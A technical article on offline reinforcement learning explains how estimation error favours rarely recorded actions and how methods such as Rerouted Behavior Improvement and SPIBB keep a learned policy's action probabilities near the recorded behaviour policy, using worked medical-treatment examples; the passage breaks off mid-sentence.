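# Limiting a learned policy's action probabilities to a range around a reference policy

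## Offline reinforcement learning and the problem of unseen actions

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make decisions that bring a high reward. Usually the program learns by making decisions, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, the program must learn to decide better using only a fixed record of somebody else's decisions and their results. Programs trained this way tend to favour decisions that rarely appear in the record, because they are most likely to misjudge the value of those decisions. One remedy is to keep the probability of each option, in every situation, within a range around its probability in the record.

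People accept the limits of a fixed record because learning by trial and error is often not possible. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give the examples of clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where the environment includes patients, students or users. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, so a program that learned by trial and error would have to make its early mistakes on real patients. But hospitals keep treatment histories, which the program can learn from instead.

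### States, actions, policies and values

Suppose a family doctor treats high blood pressure. The state, s, is what the doctor knows about the patient at a visit (blood pressure, age, current drugs). The action, a, is the treatment the doctor prescribes. The reward, r, is a number expressing the patient's health over the following months, and s′ is the patient's new state at the next visit. The offline dataset is a long list of quadruples (s, a, r, s′).

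A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The behaviour policy, β(a|s), is the policy that produced the record. Here it describes how the doctors chose treatments. Usually nobody has written it down, so it has to be estimated. The simplest estimate is the fraction of patients in a state who received each treatment. If 70 of 100 patients in state s received treatment A, the estimate of β(A|s) is 0.70. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a record may mix several people's habits, and that methods which rely on β can fail badly when the estimate of it is wrong. The reference policy, against which the limits are set, is nearly always β or an estimate of it.

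The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Rewards further in the future count for less: each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Q-values obey a relation that almost every algorithm in this field uses, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = expected value of r + γ · Q(s′,a′), where the policy chooses a′ in s′.

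The value of a treatment today is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the doctor will do at the next visit. A learning algorithm starts from rough estimates of these values, written Q̂. Using the recorded transitions, it repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next visit. Once the estimates have settled, the obvious policy is to always take the action with the highest Q̂, which is called the greedy policy.

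Copying β would be fairly safe but would not improve on the doctors' decisions. To do better than the doctors, the program must act differently from them, and the record may not show what would happen if it did. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe this as the main difficulty of the field.

### One decision with three treatments

Suppose doctors chose among treatments A, B and C in 100 recorded visits by patients in the same state. Each patient's return (the sum of rewards that followed) varies around the treatment's true value with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate Q̂ for a treatment is the average return of the n patients who received it, and its standard error is 1/√n. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018) writes n as the number of visits times β, so the error is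 larger for rarer actions.

| Treatment | β | Recorded patients | True value | Estimate Q̂ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.25 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The doctors' policy has a value of 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.51. The best possible policy always prescribes B and has a value of 0.60. The greedy policy always prescribes C, because C has the highest estimate, 0.9. Its actual value is 0.20, so keeping the doctors' policy would have been much better.

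C's estimate is about 1.6 standard errors above its true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, C has the highest estimate in about 17% of records with these counts and true values. Its estimate in those records averages about 0.83, so 0.9 is ordinary when C ranks first. The overestimate gets worse as the number of rare actions grows. With twenty treatments, each with five recorded patients and a true value of 0.2, the highest of the twenty estimates would average a little over 1.0.

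Even if each estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it, taking the maximum creates a steady upward bias because it favors actions whose values are overestimated. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, make the same observation about the errors of neural networks.

Suppose instead that C's true value is 0.9 and the record is unchanged. The doctors' policy is then worth 0.545 and the greedy policy 0.90, and any rule that keeps patients away from C denies them a good treatment. No method that uses only the record can distinguish this case from the one where C is worth 0.2. The five returns on C, taken alone, fit a true value of 0.9 about 3.4 times as well as they fit 0.2. The argument for caution has to come from outside the record: a suspicion that doctors had a reason for avoiding C, the knowledge that a search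 through thousands of states for the highest estimates will pick out some that are high by chance, or a wish not to do worse than present practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a cautious policy avoids poorly recorded actions even where their true value is high.

### How the error spreads

C has five records, but many actions in a real dataset have none in the state in question, so their Q̂ is not an average. In a program that stores a separate value for every state and action, an action without records keeps its arbitrary initial value, and the maximum may still select it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. A neural network instead estimates the value from similar cases in its training data, and the estimate can be far off.

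Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error and trace it to three causes. The first is a lack of data near the action. The second is that a small record distorts the program's estimate of the odds of what happens next. If two of three recorded patients on a drug recovered, the program uses a recovery rate of two thirds, whatever the real rate is. The third is that a network learns to be accurate on average over the record, so its estimates are better for common actions than for rare ones, which the new policy may prefer.

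The Bellman equation spreads the error from this state to earlier ones. Suppose that at an earlier visit the doctor chooses between two plans. Plan X brings no immediate reward and always leads to the state with treatments A, B and C. Plan Y ends the treatment and is worth 0.70. With γ = 0.9, plan X is truly worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if the doctor follows it with B. The algorithm instead computes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it takes the maximum over the estimates, which is the one for C. It therefore chooses X and then C, which together are truly worth 0.18, over Y. More records of plan X would not correct this, because the algorithm already predicts correctly where X leads. The mistake is in the estimate for C, a treatment given one visit later, and it distorts the value of plan X even though the data on X are plentiful.

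This use of one estimate to compute another is called bootstrapping. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) bounds the resulting error. The total error of Q̂(s,a) after an update is at most the new error introduced by that update plus γ times the largest expected error among the actions at the next state. If the new error never exceeds δ, repeated updates can bring the total close to δ/(1 − γ) at worst, which is 10δ for γ = 0.9 and 100δ for γ = 0.99. Errors may stay well below this bound, but many algorithms tend to increase them by training the policy and the Q-values together. An overestimate raises the training targets, the policy shifts towards the overestimated action, and the next targets depend more heavily on that action. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, describes this loop as the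 main thing that offline methods try to prevent.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, new data breaks the loop. A doctor who thought C was best would prescribe it, and ten more patients with an average return of 0.2 would lower its estimate to 0.43, below both A and B. Overestimates are even useful, because they lead the program to try actions it has little data on. An offline program prescribes nothing until training is over, so its estimate for C stays at 0.9.

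Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. They trained an offline learner on three datasets: the full history of a training run with a lot of random noise in the actions, the data of another DDPG agent as that agent collected them, and a million steps by an agent that had already mastered the task. In all three tests, the offline learner did significantly worse than the agent that had supplied the data. The second test is the most informative because both agents trained on identical data with the same algorithm, yet the gap appeared in every trial. Only the agent collecting the data was acting on its own estimates and having them corrected. In the third test, the learner soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, while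 its value estimates diverged.

More data of the same kind does not fix this. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another standard algorithm, on expert records of a simulated running robot. Its actual returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, add that the return first rose and then collapsed during training. Overfitting (learning the accidents of a small sample) can look like this, but it should shrink as the sample grows.

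These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used algorithms without any safeguard, so they illustrate the problem more than the performance of current methods. Unguarded algorithms do not always fail. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts using more or less ordinary Q-learning, though further practice improved it considerably. They also note that if the recorded decisions were uniformly random, every action would be represented and standard methods could do very well. The problem arises when the records cover only a narrow range of actions, as records of competent people at work tend to do.

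### Limits on the probability of each action

During training, the algorithm evaluates Q̂ only at states that are in the record. The action is the one input that can be unfamiliar, and the policy chooses the action. Levine and colleagues conclude that it is enough, for the purposes of training, to keep the policy's choice of actions close to β in each recorded state. (Once in use, the policy may also lead to states that the record lacks, which is a separate difficulty.) Some methods do this with a penalty or a yes-or-no threshold. In its most direct form the remedy sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every action:

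l(s,a) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ u(s,a) for every action a, with the probabilities π(a|s) summing to 1.

Within these limits, the program picks the policy with the highest average Q̂. The limits l and u are both at least 0, and l is at most u.

Such a policy exists exactly when the lower limits sum to at most 1 and the upper limits sum to at least 1. Lower limits that sum to more than 1 would force the total probability above 1, while upper limits of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 for A, B and C would keep it from exceeding 0.90. When both conditions hold, one way to construct a solution is to give each action its lower limit, then raise the actions to their upper limits one after another until the total reaches 1. The designer can also guarantee a solution by choosing limits that β satisfies, because β is then a solution itself.

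A limit on the probability ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) sets l = c_min · β and u = c_max · β for two constants, so rarer actions can gain less probability. Some policy satisfies these limits whenever c_min is at most 1 and c_max is at least 1. With c_max = 2, the probability of treatment C can rise from 0.05 to at most 0.10, however high its estimate, and that of B from 0.25 to at most 0.50.

Bounding the ratio also helps in evaluating a new policy from old records. Jiang and Xie describe a way of estimating the reward a new policy would earn, in which each recorded course of treatment is weighted by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the doctors'. That weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio can be as high as 2, the weight can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten visits, and a handful of patients may dominate the estimate. Lowering the limit to 1.1 keeps the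 weight below 2.6 and makes the evaluation trustworthy, but the policy then hardly differs from the doctors'.

The designer can also limit the probability itself, for instance by requiring that π(a|s) stay within 0.20 of β(a|s). The policy can then choose A with a probability between 0.50 and 0.90, a moderate change for a treatment that 70 recorded patients received. It can choose C with a probability of up to 0.25, five times the recorded rate, even though only five recorded patients received C.

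A third kind of limit applies to a distance between the two policies, summed over all actions, with no separate limit for each action. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a density constraint. One such distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences |π(a|s) − β(a|s)|. A limit of 0.20 on it allows the program to move 0.20 of probability from A to B, which raises the true value from 0.51 to 0.53. Moving the 0.20 to C instead gives the same distance, so it is also allowed, but it lowers the true value to 0.45. A program that relies on the estimates will choose C.

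KL divergence, the sum of π(a|s) · log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)), does reflect the difference because it includes the ratio. With natural logarithms, the move to B gives a divergence of about 0.10 and the move to C about 0.23. But KL divergence does not limit any single ratio. An action with β = 0.0001 can become a hundred times as likely for a total KL divergence of about 0.04, provided the other actions keep their proportions.

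Limits on probability ratios and on KL divergence both compare π with β, and both ignore how many patients each estimate is based on. Suppose the doctors had spread their patients evenly over ten treatments, with ten thousand records of each. Every estimate would be excellent, and the right policy would be to prescribe the best treatment to everybody. A ratio limit of 2 would cap that treatment's probability at 0.20. A tight limit on KL divergence would also force the program to keep prescribing the other nine, because prescribing only one of ten equally common treatments gives a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

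## Rerouted behaviour improvement and its two-sided limits

Rerouted Behavior Improvement (RBI) limits the probability ratio from both sides, so no action becomes much more or less likely than it was in the recorded data. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus designed it in *Safe Policy Learning from Observations* (2018) for learning from recorded games by many players of mixed skill. They wanted a program that would play better than the average player without first practising the game. The method copies the average behaviour in the data and estimates the value of each action under that behaviour. It then moves probability towards the actions with higher estimates, as far as the limits allow. A revised version, *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, appeared at IJCAI in 2020.

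### How estimation errors lower the value of a new policy

The limits follow from a calculation of how much harm an error in Q̂ can do. Suppose the record contains N_s visits to state s, and the returns after action a have a standard deviation of σ. The behaviour policy chose a in about N_s β(a|s) of those visits. An average of N independent returns has a variance of σ²/N, so the standard error of Q̂(s,a) is

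σ / √(N_s β(a|s)).

Treatment C occurs 1/14 as often as A, so with the same σ its standard error is √14, or about 3.7, times as large. The returns are independent only if the program counts just the first occurrence of each state-action pair in an episode. Sarafian and colleagues expect a similar argument to hold for values learned by bootstrapping, because they cite an error bound whose random part also shrinks as the square root of N_s β(a|s) grows.

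Now let Q^β be the true Q-value when the doctors' policy β makes all later decisions, and let ε(s,a) = Q^β(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) be the error. For C, ε = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Write V^π(s) for the value of starting in s and following π. The difference between a new policy and the old one is

V^π(s) − V^β(s) = Σ ρ^π(s′|s) Σ (π(a|s′) − β(a|s′)) · Q^β(s′,a),

where the outer sum runs over states s′ and the inner sum over actions a. The weight ρ^π(s′|s) is the expected number of visits that π makes to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. To see why the formula holds, imagine switching from β to π one visit at a time. Using π for the first visit only, and β from then on, changes the value by the inner sum at s. Using π for the second visit as well adds the inner sum at whatever state comes next, multiplied by γ, and so on.

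Replacing Q^β with Q̂ + ε splits the difference into two parts. One is the improvement that the program expects from its estimates. The other comes from the errors, and with its sign reversed it is the improvement penalty:

E(s) = Σ ρ^π(s′|s) Σ ε(s′,a) · (β(a|s′) − π(a|s′)).

If π is at least as good as β in every state according to Q̂, the expected improvement is never negative, so V^π(s) ≥ V^β(s) − E(s). Sarafian and colleagues prove this by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. The shorter argument here is the one that *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses for a related method.

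For a single visit with treatments A, B and C, the estimated value of the doctors' policy is 0.545. This is above its true value of 0.51 because it includes the overestimate for C. The greedy policy always prescribes C, so the estimated improvement is 0.9 − 0.545 = 0.355. The penalty is −0.7 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.665, so the actual change is 0.355 − 0.665 = −0.31, which lowers the value from 0.51 to 0.20.

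Nobody knows the errors in advance, but the standard error tells us their typical size. Leaving aside the weight ρ^π, each term ε · (β − π) has a variance of

(σ² / N_s) · (β(a|s) − π(a|s))² / β(a|s).

Doubling the change in an action's probability therefore multiplies the variance by four, and making the same change to an action that is ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. A limit on the size of the change would bound the numerator but would not account for the division by β.

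The standard deviation of the whole penalty is at most the sum of the standard deviations of its terms, so keeping every term small keeps the penalty small. Sarafian and colleagues also claim that the variance of the penalty is at least the sum of the variances of its terms, because the errors are positively correlated. This does not follow, since β − π is positive for some actions and negative for others. If Q̂ overestimates all three treatments by the same amount, the errors cancel and the penalty is zero. The argument for the limits uses only the upper bound, so this mistake does not affect it.

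A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes π was chosen independently of Q̂, when the program actually chooses π using Q̂ and so favours overestimated actions. The penalty is then positive on average rather than zero, so its variance alone understates the risk. Limiting the ratio still helps, because it limits the change in probability that multiplies each error. But the penalties can add up over a long task, because the weights ρ^π sum to 1/(1 − γ), the same factor by which bootstrapping can multiply errors.

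### The limits and the Max-Reroute algorithm

RBI requires, for every action in every state,

c_min · β(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max · β(a|s).

If π = cβ, the term (β − π)²/β becomes β(1 − c)², so for a given ratio c, a rare action adds less to the variance than a common one. Over all the actions in a state, these terms sum to at most the larger of (1 − c_min)² and (c_max − 1)². With c_min = 0.5 and c_max = 1.5, the sum is at most 0.25. If the state has 100 visits, σ = 1 and the errors are independent, the penalty there has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, regardless of the number of treatments.

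Finding the policy with the highest average Q̂ within these limits is a linear program, because the average and all the constraints are linear in the probabilities. The Max-Reroute algorithm solves it directly. It starts every action at its lower limit and raises the actions to their upper limits in order of Q̂, highest first, until the probabilities sum to 1. With limits of (0.5, 1.5), the run for the three treatments looks like this:

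| Step | A | B | C | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each its lower limit | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Raise C to its upper limit | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| Raise B to its upper limit | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Give the rest to A | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0 |

The new policy has a true value of 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.515, slightly above the doctors' 0.51. Moving 0.125 of probability from A to B adds 0.0125, and moving 0.025 from A to C subtracts 0.0075. The program still mistakenly favours C, but doing so now reduces the value only slightly.

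The limits also make the gain small. Always prescribing B would add 0.09 to the value of the doctors' policy, but RBI adds only 0.005. If C were really worth 0.9, RBI would reach a value of 0.5675, while the greedy policy would reach 0.90.

Going down the ranking gives the best result because moving probability from a lower-ranked action to a higher-ranked one always raises the sum. The resulting policy is at least as good as β whenever the estimates are exact. Relative to β's average value in a state, the gains of the better actions and the losses of the worse ones cancel exactly when weighted by β's probabilities. Max-Reroute multiplies the probability of every better action by at least as much as that of any worse action, so under the new policy the gains are at least as large as the losses.

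Only the order of the estimates matters, so the program would return the same policy if the estimate for C were 9 instead of 0.9. Sarafian and colleagues suspect that this makes the method more resistant to errors, and it clearly helps when a network's estimates are in the right order but on the wrong scale. But C would also receive its full increase if its estimate were 0.61, only 0.01 above B's. The limits also don't depend on σ, so a treatment with very variable results gets the same range as an equally common one with predictable results.

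The program can solve each state separately when it reaches that state, so it need not train another network to represent the improved policy. The 2018 version describes this approach as the best guess available without a model of the environment. The 2020 version claims that this approach directly maximises the total improvement over β. That claim is too strong, because an action with a slightly lower Q^β may lead to states where the new policy can improve more on β, and a calculation for one state alone does not account for this.

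### What each limit does

The upper limit keeps the policy close to actions whose results are in the record. If β(a|s) is zero, π(a|s) must be zero too, however high the network's estimate for that action. The lower limit keeps the policy from dropping an action that people often chose but that looks bad in a small record.

The lower limit made no difference in the run above. A ended at 0.55, well above its lower limit of 0.35, because the upper limits on B and C left at least 0.55 for it. The lower limit matters when a common action has the highest estimate. Suppose another record had given estimates of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. With the true values and counts used here, A's average exceeds B's in about a third of records. With limits of (0, 2), A could get all the probability, and the program would never prescribe B again. With limits of (0.5, 1.5), it would prescribe A with probability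 0.85, B with 0.125 and C with 0.025.

This hardly matters in a single decision, because the true values of the two policies are 0.50 and 0.505, but it can matter a great deal in a long task. If the only way forward at some point is an action the policy never takes, the program will not get past that point, however well it would have played afterwards.

The variance formula supports the upper limit much more strongly than the lower one. Dropping an action completely contributes (β − π)²/β = β, so all the dropped actions together contribute at most 1. Raising the probability of action C to 1 contributes 18.05. The formula shows no sudden change when c_min reaches zero, and the argument for keeping c_min above zero rests mostly on experiments.

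Sarafian and colleagues leave the choice of limits to judgement. They suggest a low c_min when the recorded players made many mistakes and a high one when an error could have severe consequences. They would base c_max on the size of the dataset and how much the recorded players explored.

### Why total variation and KL(β‖π) leave the ratio free

A limit of 0.25 on total variation allows every policy that satisfies the RBI limits of (0.5, 1.5), and many others. To maximise the estimated value under this limit, the program moves 0.25 of the probability from the lowest-ranked actions to the highest-ranked one, in this case from A to C. The last two columns of the table show C's variance term and the standard deviation of the penalty from all three treatments, assuming independent errors.

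| Policy | A | B | C | True value | (β − π)²/β for C | Standard deviation of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| RBI (0.5, 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.515 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Total variation 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.435 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 18.05 | 0.44 |

The program moves ten times as much probability to C under the total-variation limit as under RBI, so C's term, which grows with the square of the probability moved, is a hundred times larger. Even with RBI, the standard deviation of the penalty exceeds the expected improvement of 0.0225. A hundred visits to one state make a large loss there unlikely, but they don't guarantee an improvement.

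The total-variation limit would also let the policy raise the probability of a treatment D that no doctor had ever prescribed from 0 to 0.25. The ratio of D's new probability to its old one would be infinite, and its Q̂ would be a guess because the data would contain no outcomes for D.

Limiting KL(β‖π), the sum of β(a|s) · log(β(a|s)/π(a|s)), leaves a similar gap. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used algorithm for online learning, limits this quantity, averaged over states. Because the sum weights each action by β, an action with β = 0 contributes nothing to it. If a state has two actions with β = (1, 0) and the new policy is (1 − α, α), the divergence is −log(1 − α), so a limit of δ allows α to rise to 1 − e^(−δ). With δ = 0.1, the new policy can choose the untried action about 9.5% of the time.

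In an appendix, Sarafian and colleagues use this example but give the largest α as e^(−δ), which is the probability left for the first action, not the most that the second can receive. Their conclusion still holds, because any α above zero makes the ratio infinite when β is zero.

They go further and say that KL divergence encourages the choice of unknown actions, which overstates the problem. Moving 0.25 from A to the unrecorded treatment D gives a KL(β‖π) of about 0.31, while moving it from A to B gives about 0.14. The penalty is therefore larger for the unrecorded treatment, but it is finite, so a high enough Q̂ can outweigh it. The reversed divergence, KL(π‖β), rules out actions with β = 0. Under a penalty based on it, how far the probabilities of the other actions can rise depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas RBI's limits are the same at any scale.

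### Tests on small problems

The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options with random rewards and no later consequences. In the 2020 version, the options have average rewards of −1 and 1. The program receives a batch of rewards and changes its policy once. Sarafian and colleagues found that the greedy change was better when the behaviour policy had chosen the better option at most half the time. When the behaviour policy was already good, the greedy change often produced a worse policy, while RBI still produced a better one.

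Let p be the probability that the behaviour policy gives to the better option, and let P be the chance that the batch ranks the two options correctly. The greedy policy gains 2(1 − p) if the ranking is right and loses 2p if it is wrong. Its average change in value is therefore 2(P − p), so it helps on average only if P exceeds p. RBI with limits of (0.5, 1.5) shifts probability equal to half the smaller of p and 1 − p towards the option the batch ranks higher. Its average change is (2P − 1) times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is positive whenever P exceeds one half.

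The benefit of the limits depends on how good the recorded decisions were. If P = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the greedy policy loses 0.2 on average and RBI gains 0.06. If p = 0.5 instead, the greedy policy gains 0.6 and RBI gains only 0.3. The guarantee for RBI relies on the two limits being equally far from 1. With c_min = 0 and a very large c_max, RBI becomes the greedy policy.

In a second test, the program kept learning from new rewards, starting with ten random choices and then exploring with a probability of 0.1. The limits now applied to the ratio between each new policy and the previous one. Sarafian and colleagues gave one option's rewards a standard deviation of 1 and the other's 12. When the worse option was noisier, all methods found the better one quickly, though RBI was slightly slower than the rest. When the better option was noisier, RBI learned fastest at first, followed by a method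 based on KL(π‖β).

The noise matters more in the second case because a wrong early choice is harder to correct. If each option receives five of the first ten tries, the worse option looks better about 36% of the time. A greedy program then mostly chooses the worse option and collects little new data on the better one. RBI keeps at least half of the better option's probability at each update, so it continues to learn about that option. RBI's advantage shrank over time when the program averaged all past rewards equally, but persisted when the program gave more weight to recent rewards.

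The 2018 version includes a test with sequences of decisions, in which a simulated taxi carries passengers across a grid. The data came from two drivers, each of whom drove perfectly in some states and partly at random in the others. With small and medium datasets, RBI scored higher than a step limited by total variation. With large datasets it scored lower, because the estimates had become accurate and RBI's more cautious step no longer helped.

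The researchers also tried giving random values to actions missing from the data, to imitate a neural network's unreliable estimates. RBI was unaffected, because an action with β = 0 keeps a probability of zero. The total-variation step performed worse than the drivers it had learned from.

### Learning from human Atari players

The main offline test used a public dataset of volunteers playing four Atari games, with about 1,000 episodes per game. One neural network estimated β by learning to predict the players' actions, and another learned to predict the final returns. People react with a delay, so the researchers trained the first network to predict the action a tenth of a second ahead. They then compared one RBI step with several alternatives.

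In the table from Sarafian and colleagues, "cloning" means playing by the estimated β without improvement. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a training objective that stops rewarding changes in the ratio beyond a set range, here 0.5 on either side of 1. DQfD (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations) learns values by bootstrapping and adds a term that favours the recorded actions.

| Method | Qbert | MsPacman | Space Invaders | Montezuma's Revenge |
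|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 3401 | 3024 | 634 | 1436 |
| Cloning | 8562 | 1519 | 678 | 1761 |
| RBI (0.5, 1.5) | 12123 | 1550 | 709 | 2379 |
| RBI (0.25, 1.75) | 13254 | 1638 | 682 | 2431 |
| RBI (0, 2) | 14494 | 1565 | 675 | 473 |
| Total variation 0.25 | 5089 | 1352 | 573 | 390 |
| PPO 0.5 | 14089 | 1528 | 547 | 388 |
| DQfD | 1404 | 83 | 402 | 1315 |

RBI with limits of (0.5, 1.5) scored above cloning in all four games, by 42% in Qbert and 35% in Montezuma's Revenge, while the total-variation step scored below cloning in all four. This comparison is the most direct evidence for limiting the ratio, because both methods started from the same β and Q̂, and every policy within RBI's limits was also within the total-variation limit of 0.25.

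The table gives no error bars. RBI led cloning by only 31 points in both MsPacman and Space Invaders, and either lead could be chance. The larger differences in Qbert and Montezuma's Revenge are more convincing, though how much they would vary between training runs is unknown.

Montezuma's Revenge is the most relevant game to the lower limit. RBI scored 2379 with limits of (0.5, 1.5) and 2431 with (0.25, 1.75), but only 473 with (0, 2). All three settings rank the actions in the same way. The first raises the probability of the better-ranked half of the recorded behaviour by 50% and lowers that of the other half by 50%. The second changes both by 75%, and the third by 100%, which removes the lower-ranked half entirely.

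Sarafian and colleagues attribute the collapse to good actions whose probability fell to zero because of errors in Q̂. This is plausible because the game awards points only after long sequences of correct moves, so a policy that never makes one required move may earn nothing. The upper limit is a less likely cause, since it rose by only a seventh between (0.25, 1.75) and (0, 2). The total-variation step and PPO can also reduce an action's probability to zero, and they scored 390 and 388.

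This evidence comes from one game. The researchers also changed both limits together and did not try (0, 1.75) or (0.25, 2), which would have separated their effects. In Qbert, (0, 2) gave the highest score in the table. A lower limit of zero seems to be a gamble that succeeds when the discarded actions were mistakes.

RBI limits action probabilities to a range around the estimated β, so it can prevent a large departure from the clone but cannot repair a bad clone. In MsPacman, cloning scored only half the human average, and no RBI setting came close to making up the difference. In Qbert, cloning scored far above the average player, which the researchers attribute to better players surviving longer and so supplying more of the recorded decisions.

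### What the method assumes

RBI estimates Q̂ for the recorded behaviour by averaging whole returns rather than taking a maximum over later actions. This avoids the feedback through which an overestimate for C made plan X look better than plan Y. The average estimated return after X is 0.9 × 0.545 = 0.49, so RBI correctly ranks Y higher, at 0.70. But RBI also misses plans that are better only if later decisions improve. If Y were worth 0.50, RBI would still rank it above X, although X followed by B is worth 0.54.

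Finding such a plan would normally take several rounds of evaluating the improved policy and improving it again. RBI makes only one improvement from a fixed record. Sarafian and colleagues tried further rounds on their finite data, and every attempt reduced the overall score. This is probably because the record contains the old policy's returns but not the new one's, so the second evaluation has to rely on the kind of extrapolation that the first one avoided.

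Mixing data from many players is also a problem because the average return after an action depends on how the players who chose it continued, and they may differ from the rest. If the doctors who prescribe C are also unusually good at follow-up care, C will look better than it would if average doctors prescribed it. Sarafian and colleagues call the resulting estimates pseudo-values and argue that RBI needs only their ranking to be right. In the taxi problem, the ranking was close to the true one and got closer as the number of drivers grew, but human players could differ from one another in ways that simulated drivers do not.

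The limits also depend on the estimate of β. If a network estimates that doctors prescribe C with probability 0.10 when the true rate is 0.05, an upper limit of 1.5 lets the new policy prescribe C with probability 0.15, three times the true rate. If the network gives a small positive probability to a treatment that no doctor ever used, RBI may increase that probability too. These errors are most likely for rare actions, where the upper limit matters most.

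### Use in online learning

Sarafian and colleagues also used RBI in ordinary online training on 12 Atari games, with limits of (0.1, 2) and a 10% share of the greedy policy. RBI scored higher than their own implementation of Ape-X, a distributed form of Q-learning, in seven games and lower in four. It beat the published scores of Rainbow, another Q-learning program, in nine games and lost in two. All three tied in the remaining game, Freeway. The reference policy in these runs was the program's own recent policy, which moved as training went on, so an action's probability could double repeatedly. Further play could also correct mistaken estimates. The results therefore show that RBI can make online learning more efficient, but they provide little evidence about its safety on a fixed record.

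## SPIBB and limits set by how often an action was tried

RBI allows every action the same relative change, whether its estimate comes from five patients or fifty thousand. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, which sets its limits by counting records. The new policy repeats the old one wherever the record holds too few cases of an action in a given state, and can follow the estimates without restriction where it holds enough. The method is designed for settings where a bad policy would stay in use for a long time, such as crop management and clinical tests, where results may take years to appear, and software on many devices that nobody can patch.

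In SPIBB, "baseline" means the reference policy, which here is the doctors' policy β. "Bootstrapping" means falling back on that baseline, not computing one estimate from another.

### Safe policy improvement

A method for safe policy improvement takes a record, a tolerated loss ζ and a failure probability δ. It must return a policy π whose value from the starting state s₀ satisfies

V^π(s₀) ≥ V^β(s₀) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ.

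With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if many hospitals each ran the method on their own records, about 95% or more of them would get a policy at most 0.01 worse than their doctors' current policy. Copying β meets this condition, so a useful method must also improve on β when the records allow it.

One approach is to look for the policy with the highest worst-case improvement over β across all environments compatible with the record. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow showed in 2016 that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They also showed that ordinary learning is safe if the record contains every action in every state often enough. Real records almost never meet this condition, since a single untried action violates it. SPIBB requires enough records only for the actions whose probability it changes freely.

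### The two rules

Let N(s,a) be the number of times the record contains action a in state s, and call the pair rare if N(s,a) is below a threshold N∧. The first rule, Π_b, fixes the probability of a rare action:

π(a|s) = β(a|s) if N(s,a) < N∧.

The second rule, Π≤b, only caps it:

π(a|s) ≤ β(a|s) if N(s,a) < N∧.

Under both rules, a well-sampled action can have any probability from 0 to 1, provided that the total is 1.

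The program first builds a model of the environment from the average rewards and the observed frequencies of the next states. It then alternates between computing the Q-values of its current policy in that model and improving the policy within the rule, until nothing changes. The improvement step for Π_b has three parts:

1. Give each rare action its probability under β.
2. Add up the probabilities that β gives to the well-sampled actions.
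3. Give that whole sum to the well-sampled action with the highest Q̂.

For Π≤b, the program goes through the actions from highest to lowest Q̂. It gives each rare action at most its probability under β, and gives the first well-sampled action all the remaining probability. This is the Max-Reroute procedure with all lower limits set to 0 and upper limits set to β for rare actions and 1 for the others.

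With N∧ = 10, treatment C counts as rare because only five patients received it, so it keeps its probability of 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to B, which has a higher estimate than A. The new policy for A, B and C is therefore (0, 0.95, 0.05). Its true value is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the doctors' policy, 0.515 for RBI and 0.60 for the best possible policy. Π≤b gives the same result, because C ranks first but is capped at 0.05, and the remaining 0.95 goes to B.

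The outcome depends on N∧ in jumps:

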